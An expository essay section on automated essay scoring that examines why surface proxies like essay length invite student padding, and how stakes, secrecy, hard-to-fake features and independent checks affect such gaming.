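A writing test has to rely on proxies because nobody can observe writing ability directly. Shermis and Burstein compare Page's trins and proxes to the latent and observed variables of social science, which researchers use to infer what they can't see from what they can. Course exams make the same kind of inference when they cover some of the material and treat the answers as evidence about the rest. In the foreword to Shermis and Burstein's book, Bereiter complains that such exams encourage students and teachers to concentrate on what they think will be on the test. This is the same problem as padding, and it occurs whether a person or a computer grades the test.

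Human readers also rely on proxies. Bereiter describes research from the 1980s in which Sarah Friedman mixed essays by professional writers with essays by students. Readers did not give the professional essays especially high holistic ratings. Perhaps they were looking for the usual signs of a good student essay, which professionals had no reason to include. Human readers do have an advantage over scoring programs, because they can notice when a proxy has stopped working, for example when a paragraph appears twice.

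A proxy is safe if faking it takes as much effort as learning the skill. In a handwritten exam without a dictionary, the main way to spell difficult words correctly is to learn them. Good spelling does not improve an argument, but students who want a higher spelling score will mostly have to become better spellers. Miller and colleagues show with a mathematical example that a scorer can encourage improvement even if it uses only a feature that has no effect on quality, as long as improving the skill and the feature together takes less effort than raising the feature alone.

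The effort needed to fake a feature can change. Essay length may be a fairly good proxy for ability in a foreign language until a test-preparation company publishes a template that students can memorize. Length then becomes a worse proxy, even though the test has not changed.

### When a surface proxy is tolerable

Padding is worthwhile for a student if, roughly speaking:

points gained × value of a point > effort + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

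When the stakes are low, an extra point is worth less to students. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their ability to game the measure and less about how they would naturally behave. In the numerical model, when padding is unrelated to quality, it accounts for half of the variation in length if its standard deviation is 1 and four fifths if it is 2, at which point length mainly measures how much students pad.

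Frankel and Kartik also find that when more people can see the results, the results can become less informative for those who already used them. A teacher might learn a good deal from the scores on practice essays. If the school starts using the same scores to place students in classes, the students have a reason to pad their essays, and the teacher learns less from the scores.

A cutoff matters most to students who are near it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) presents a model in which people close to the cutoff choose manipulation that may not work because it is easier than improvement, even though improvement is certain to work. If students behave this way, padding will be most common among those whose placement is already hardest to decide.

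Keeping the scoring formula secret discourages padding because students don't know how many points it would gain them. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Kleinberg and Raghavan say it also favors insiders. If only some students learn the formula, scores can rank students less accurately than if it were published. Suppose half the students, regardless of writing quality, know that length counts and add filler equal to two standard deviations of the original essay lengths, while the rest add none. The amount of filler then varies as much as the original lengths did, and the correlation between length and quality falls from .60 to .42. If everyone knew and added the same amount, the correlation would return to .60, although twice as many essays would contain filler.

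Features that are hard to fake protect better against gaming, because they work even when the stakes are high and the formula is public. Length offers little protection, since most students can add a sentence of filler in less than a minute.

Independent checks make padding more likely to be caught and can reduce the points it gains. But a check is independent only if it does not share the scorer's weakness. A second program fitted to the same readers' scores would probably reward length too, and so might a human reader. Portfolios, which Perelman considers the most promising way to assess writing, are a more independent check. They contain work that students did over a longer period, often for assignments with a set length, so padding is less likely to help.

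One of these protections can sometimes make up for the lack of another. Rewarding length may do little harm in a practice tool, even if every student knows about it, because nothing important depends on the score. In a high-stakes exam scored only by computer, secrecy is the only protection for a feature as easy to fake as length, and PEG's developers gave up that secrecy when they published the formula.
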